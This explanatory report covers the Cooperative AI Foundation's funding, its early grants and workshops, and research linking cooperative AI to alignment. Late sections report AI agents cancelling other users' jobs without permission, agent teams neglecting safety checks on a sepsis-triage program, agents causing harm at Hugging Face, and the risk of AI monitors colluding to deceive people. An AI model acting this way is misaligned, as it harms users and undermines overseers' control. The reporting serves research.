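The report for 2023 lists a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from CAIF's funder, and the report for 2024 lists one of $11.4 million. These amounts were about equal at the exchange rates of the time, so they are probably the same commitment. CAIF had already recorded about £2.8 million (roughly $3.5 million) in grants by the end of 2022. Together with the $11.4 million, this comes to about $15 million, which suggests that the four-year commitment was the rest of the original pledge.

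CAIF made few grants before 2023. By the end of 2024 it had given out about £3.1 million of the £7.1 million it had received and still held £2.7 million in reserves. Most of its other spending went on staff and events.

### Where the money came from

CERR said its purpose was to support research on how to improve the quality of life of future generations. According to a wiki entry on the EA Forum (2021), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, CERR began in 2019 and funded work on AI, game theory, population ethics, and peace and conflict. It changed its name to Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and later to Macroscopic Ventures, the name CAIF used in the accounts it approved in July 2025.

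CERR's wealth changed quickly around the time of the pledge. According to the wiki, CERR had about $45 million in assets in late 2020, $350 million in late May 2021 and $550 million that September, most of it hard to sell quickly. By July 2022 its assets had fallen to about $200 million. The $15 million for CAIF equaled a third of CERR's assets in late 2020 but only about 4% of them a few weeks after the announcement.

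Press coverage has linked some of this money to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices* summarises a report from the *Wall Street Journal*'s bankruptcy news service. Donnelly was one of the first employees of Alameda Research, a trading firm closely tied to FTX, and became FTX's chief of staff in 2019. FTX offered early employees its own digital token, FTT, for 5 cents each, a few weeks before public trading opened at $1.

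Donnelly asked to take $562,000 of his salary in FTT, about 11.2 million tokens, which FTX sent to CERR as a grant at his request. They would have been worth about $11.2 million at the opening price. The *Journal* reported that CERR made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked at FTX.

According to Mintz's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, Donnelly's lawyer told the newspaper that the tokens were unpaid wages and did not belong to FTX. The lawyer added that Donnelly had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct. CAIF received further instalments from CERR in 2023 and 2024, after FTX's collapse.

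CERR also invested in AI. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry, its investments included Anthropic's Series A and Series B rounds. CAIF's main funder therefore had a financial interest in a company that one of CAIF's trustees had co-founded. The same entry says that Macroscopic now aims to reduce existential risks from conflict (partly through cooperative AI), prevent catastrophic misuse of AI and improve the welfare of AI systems. Macroscopic gave away about $30 million in 2025.

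### The first grants

CAIF's first major grant was $500,000 for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which Conitzer was to lead at Carnegie Mellon University. The grant runs from 2021 to 2025 and also helps pay for workshops, online seminars and visiting researchers. CERR gave the lab another $3 million directly, a commitment the EA Forum's wiki dates to September 2021. In its undated announcement, CAIF said the lab would develop a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on getting them to cooperate.

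In February 2022, Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall* reported Conitzer's reasons for the work. Independent AI systems did not yet interact in many situations, but he expected such interactions to become much more common as people handed more decisions to AI. Humans cannot always step in. A self-driving car, for example, has no time to ask someone what to do.

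CAIF also announced $200,000 for Christian Schroeder de Witt, who was joining Jakob Foerster's new lab at the University of Oxford. CAIF now lists the grant as £166,370 for 2021 to 2023. The grant paid for the lab's first postdoctoral researcher. The lab studies how agents can take into account that other agents are also learning, and perhaps influence what they learn. An agent with this skill might teach a selfish partner that cooperating is in its interest, or teach it to accept a bad deal, as extortioners do in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

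Both grants went to people close to CAIF's founders. Conitzer had organised the 2020 workshop with four of the five trustees, and Foerster had written the Hanabi paper with Edward Hughes, who co-wrote the agenda. This was a quick way to support established researchers in a very small field, but others had little chance to compete. CAIF said it could not yet accept applications, except possibly for small grants in urgent or exceptional cases.

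CAIF's first grant round was still in progress at the end of 2022. In 2024 it received just over 350 applications, funded three for a total of £657,000, and asked two other applicants to revise their proposals.

### The workshop of December 2021

The second Cooperative AI workshop was held at NeurIPS on 14 December 2021, again online. Hughes and Natasha Jaques of Google Brain opened it, according to the NeurIPS (2021) programme. The organising committee named in the NeurIPS (2021) call for papers also included Foerster, and Kalesha Bullard and Noam Brown of Facebook. Brown had helped build Facebook's Diplomacy agent. The speakers included Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics, on cultural evolution and human cooperation, and Bo An of Nanyang Technological University, on learning to coordinate in complex environments.

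The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) planned to support workshops at major AI conferences, and its *Cooperative AI Workshops* page includes this one. CAIF spent £26,010 on events in the year to June 2022, more than on staff, according to its accounts.

The workshop's description, *Cooperative AI*, separates the problem of giving agents a reason to cooperate from that of coordinating once they have one. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma lack a reason to cooperate, so researchers need algorithms that do well in such games and also encourage others to cooperate. Two drivers on an unmarked road already have a reason to cooperate and only need to coordinate.

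The organisers gave the example of "zero-shot coordination", in which an agent has to work with a partner it has never met. The agents in the Hanabi and Overcooked studies had struggled with this.

Many mixed-motive games involve both problems. In Chicken, the drivers have to coordinate on one of two outcomes but disagree about which is better.

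## Cooperative AI and alignment, from 2020 to 2026

AI alignment is the problem of giving an AI system the aims that its principal, the person or body it acts for, intends. Dafoe and colleagues left most of this problem outside Cooperative AI. They described alignment as "vertical" coordination between a principal and a machine, in which the principal's wishes take priority. Their own field centered on "horizontal" coordination between several principals whose preferences all count. Researchers in Cooperative AI take those preferences as given and look for ways to satisfy them better.

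If alignment succeeds, an assistant and its user have a common interest, but the assistant may still deal badly with everyone else. Suppose one assistant is buying a used car for its user and another is selling it for the owner. The user values the car at $10,000. The owner's lowest acceptable price is either $2,000 or $8,000, and the buying assistant thinks the two are equally likely. It can make one final offer. An offer of $8,000 always succeeds and gains its user $2,000. An offer of $2,000 succeeds half the time and then gains $8,000, for an average of $4,000, so the assistant offers $2,000.

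If the seller's minimum is really $8,000, the deal fails, although both users would have been $1,000 better off at a price of $9,000. The seller's assistant could have announced the $8,000 minimum, but it would have had a reason to announce the same figure if the minimum were $2,000. Both assistants served their users faithfully, and better alignment with those users would not have saved the deal.

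Dafoe and colleagues did not always keep to this boundary. They counted learning other people's preferences as a cooperative skill, while noting that much of the interest in it came from work on safety and alignment. They also drew a person and an assistant as two players in a cooperation game, and then drew two such pairs dealing with each other. The buyer's assistant has to learn what its own user would pay and guess what the seller would accept, and similar techniques may help with both. The two questions are therefore easier to separate than the research on them. The boundary also leaves out training the assistants to care about the other side, which would change the preferences that Cooperative AI takes as given.

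### Two agendas from safety researchers

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) appeared six months before the DeepMind agenda. It examined how AI could lead to human extinction, without arguing that this was likely, and discussed 29 research directions that might help prevent it. Critch and Krueger were most concerned about "prepotent" AI, which would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and could not be stopped by any group of people.

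Critch and Krueger thought that such a disaster need not come from a single system or developer. In one of their examples, a company deploys a powerful system that lacks some key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that provides that ability, and the first system finds the algorithm and uses it. Neither group checked what the combination would do.

Critch and Krueger classified relationships between people and AI systems by the number of each, with the number of people first. "Single/single" delegation means one person or unified institution relying on one system, and "multi/multi" means several relying on several. Most technical safety research had dealt with the single/single case. Critch and Krueger expected this case to be short-lived, because once one person could delegate effectively to a powerful system, others would want to share control of it or copy it.

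They considered whether people could manage the result without new technical tools. As evidence that people could, they cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. As evidence against this, they cited the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted and made the stock market fall sharply. They did not decide between these views, but argued that researchers should prepare for the multi/multi case before society needed the solutions.

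The other agenda was *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to reduce "s-risks", or risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. The centre considered conflict one of the most important sources of these risks, and its researchers were especially worried that powerful AI agents, or people using AI, might make threats against altruistic values. The agenda therefore drew on international relations and decision theory as well as machine learning.

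These fears led to different priorities. Coercion is central to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, while Dafoe and colleagues treated it mainly as a possible side effect of better cooperative skills. A flash crash involves no threats, and Critch and Krueger worried about both unintended and intended harm. They also listed vertical and horizontal problems together because either could contribute to extinction.

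The Center on Long-Term Risk soon commented on the DeepMind agenda in a post about its own multi-agent work, citing Cooperative AI and ARCHES as examples of work with motives other than preventing s-risks. It argued that making powerful systems more cooperative was "robustly valuable" for everyone who wanted to shape the long-run future. Jesse Clifton, who worked at the centre, was less confident in 2022, when he warned that some cooperative skills also make threats more credible.

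### One machine with several people to serve

Some alignment researchers brought their work to the 2020 workshop. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game, an alignment model in which a robot helps a person while learning what that person wants, to several people. In the original game, the person and the robot share a goal, so the person has every reason to teach the robot honestly. With several people, the robot tries to maximise their total welfare while each person pursues their own goals.

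Suppose a robot divides its time between cleaning and gardening by copying the average of two people's demonstrations. Ann wants it to spend 60% of its time cleaning, and Ben wants 20%. If both are honest, it spends 40%. But if Ann demonstrates 100% cleaning, the average becomes 60%, exactly what she wants. Fickinger and colleagues proved that a person can quickly calculate the best misleading demonstration for a common family of learning methods that work this way.

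A better averaging rule would not remove the problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that any method that never rewards such tactics must restrict the choice to two outcomes, let one person choose, or pick at random between methods of these kinds. The researchers' real-world example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours, partly by sending it extreme messages.

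Their remedy was to learn from work whose results matter to the people doing it. If Ann has to live with the results of her own demonstration, she loses something by cleaning too much. The researchers calculated the effect for three people voting on three options. When voters cared only about the group's decision, a third of the possible preferences were open to manipulation. This fell to a ninth when voters cared equally about the group's decision and the direct results of their own choice. The remedy would not have helped Tay, because the pranksters who misled it lost nothing by doing so.

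*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) presented an earlier version of the idea at a different workshop in July 2020, before the DeepMind agenda appeared. Alignment researchers had thus reached a horizontal problem by adding a second person to their own model.

### When agents disagree about fairness

People who want to cooperate may still disagree about what a fair deal is. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, including Dafoe and Clifton, studied what happens when the AI agents acting for these people have the same disagreement.

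In the simplest game, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, both get 0. A designer who wants the highest total should choose Bach, for a total of 5 instead of 4. One who wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible should choose Stravinsky. Both principles are impartial, but if each player's designer follows a different one, the players end up at different concerts.

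The researchers also built a game in which two agents collect coins on a grid. Some coins require both agents to collect them, which produces the highest total but benefits one agent more. Each agent can also collect certain other coins alone. Some agents learned to maximise the total, while others learned to limit inequality by letting the worse-off agent sometimes take a coin for itself. Both kinds punished a partner they judged to be cheating. A score of 0 meant that cooperation had failed completely, and 1 meant the best possible result by at least one of the two standards.

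Pairs with the same standard scored 0.82 or 0.95, while pairs with different standards scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent held which standard. The gap between 0.12 and 0.92 probably arose because only a worse-off agent that cares about inequality takes extra coins, and a partner that cares about the total then punishes this as cheating. If the better-off agent cares about inequality instead, there may be nothing to punish.

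Stastny and colleagues then made some agents flexible, so that they checked whether a partner was following another acceptable standard before punishing it. Making one agent in the worst pair flexible raised its score from 0.12 to either 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one adopts the stubborn one's standard. This gives designers a reason to make their agents stubborn, and if they all do, the original problem returns.

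The experiment used two players, two standards of fairness, and agents that knew each other's rewards, which real negotiators rarely do. It still clearly shows that agents can faithfully follow their designers' reasonable principles and fail to cooperate.

### Why alignment may not be enough

By 2025 this had become one of the Cooperative AI Foundation's main arguments. The foundation's first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), argued that aligning agents with different people cannot prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. It cited Critch and Krueger, as well as the DeepMind agenda, in support. Three of the report's 44 authors had co-written that agenda.

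The claim depends partly on what alignment means. Hammond and colleagues used the narrower and now more common definition, in which an aligned system does what its principal wants. Some writers also expect an aligned system to do good. By that standard, the assistant that risked losing the car deal to get a better price might not be aligned. But even a well-meaning assistant would need some way to find out the lowest price the seller would accept.

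The report divides failures into three kinds. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is unwanted cooperation. The report also describes seven factors that can lead to these failures. Some, such as private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments, were already in the 2020 agenda. Others concern whole populations of agents, such as errors that spread through a network or abilities that appear only when agents combine. For example, several models might each carry out one harmless-looking step of a cyberattack, so testing them separately would not reveal the danger.

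Collusion also matters for alignment because many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe use one system to check another, and they fail if the two work together to deceive people. Hammond and colleagues found very little research on how well these proposals would withstand such collusion. Cooperation between agents can also harm outsiders. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, cite a 2026 incident in which AI agents that shared the goal of solving a security task caused serious harm at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

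### Teams of language-model agents

Two studies from late 2026 tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams working on one shared task. Each team consisted of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and the study covered five Anthropic models.

In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals and had to decide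 which to sacrifice.

Teams of agents tended to sacrifice safety. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 points for the remaining two. More capable models did not always have wider gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

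The researchers attributed much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they noticed that it was missing sick patients. Across the five models, a single agent scored an estimated 24 points higher than a team. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

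Having agents chat as a group or review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write a document on what safety required. With every model, this brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task. The study covered only Anthropic's models, and another AI model judged the agents' behaviour from their transcripts.

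These teams had one principal, so their failures were miscoordination rather than a clash of interests. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single coordinator serving everyone. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios in which users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging software fixes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The table gives results for two Anthropic models when the agents in a team could exchange messages.

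| Shared resource | Measure of success | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

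In the scenarios with group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators fulfilled it about twice as often as teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it. When the researchers reran failed attempts and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams fulfilled 73% of the requests, compared with 46% in a plain rerun.

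As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had a higher total, so measuring only group welfare would have rewarded behaviour that users would probably resent.

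The comparison does not show how much of the damage came from agents having different users, because a coordinator also has all the information in one place and does not have to wait for anyone. Srinivasan and colleagues found large gaps even when every agent had the same goal, and many of the failures Paliskara and colleagues observed look more like inattention than hard bargaining. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's.

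The results also don't show that one agent should serve everyone, because the simulated users had fixed requests and did not exaggerate them to get a larger share. Real users might exaggerate, as Fickinger and colleagues had warned. People who don't trust each other may also refuse to share an agent. For such cases, Paliskara and colleagues suggest training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users, which would partly reverse the agenda's decision to take preferences as given.

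### The funding call of 2026

On 11 June 2026, before either study appeared, CAIF offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of large populations of agents deployed by different people and organisations. Its partners were Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google's charitable arm. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), researchers could apply for up to $300,000 or, in a higher tier, up to $1 million. The higher limit is twice CAIF's first major grant.

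The call has four priorities. It funds realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces, and research on how groups of agents acquire new abilities or become unstable. It also pays researchers to look for weaknesses in the systems that agents will use to prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments. The fourth priority is to find ways to monitor agents already in use and limit the harm they do collectively.

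CAIF's stated mission has hardly changed since 2021, but its emphasis has. The founders emphasised the good that more cooperative machines could do, while the call is mainly about preventing harm. Its priorities still include commitment and reputation from the original agenda, but not tools to help people cooperate with each other, such as translation software. The fourth priority, "oversight and control", is also a change of emphasis, since Dafoe and colleagues wrote in 2020 that methods of controlling machines were not the main concern of a science of cooperation.
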